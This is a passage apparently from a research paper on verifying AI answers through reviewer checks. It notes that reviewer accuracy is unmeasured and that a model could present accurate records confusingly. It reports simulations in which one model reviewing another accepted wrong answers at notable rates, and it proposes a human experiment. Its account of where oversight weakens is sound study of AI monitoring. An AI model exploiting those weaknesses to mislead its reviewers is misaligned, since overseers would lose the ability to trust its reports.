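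The figures for people in these examples are assumptions, because nobody has measured how often reviewers do such checks correctly, or how this changes with effort, expertise and tiredness. A measured average wouldn't be enough for the guarantee, because c has to hold in every round, even if the model presents accurate records in a confusing way.

Simulations with a second model as the reviewer don't fill this gap, and their results vary. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about graduate-level science, it accepted without revision 67% of the right initial answers and 15% of the wrong ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports these runs and warns that a model reviewer can miss flawed arguments and reject sound ones near the limit of its competence. The reviewer also chose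 its questions freely, without the random checks and the evidence score that the guarantee requires.

Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment with people that would compare one large check, small checks with all the evidence laid out beforehand, and small checks with evidence on request. Comparing the last two would show whether readers do better when they can question the model than when the writer puts the evidence in fixed places from the start.
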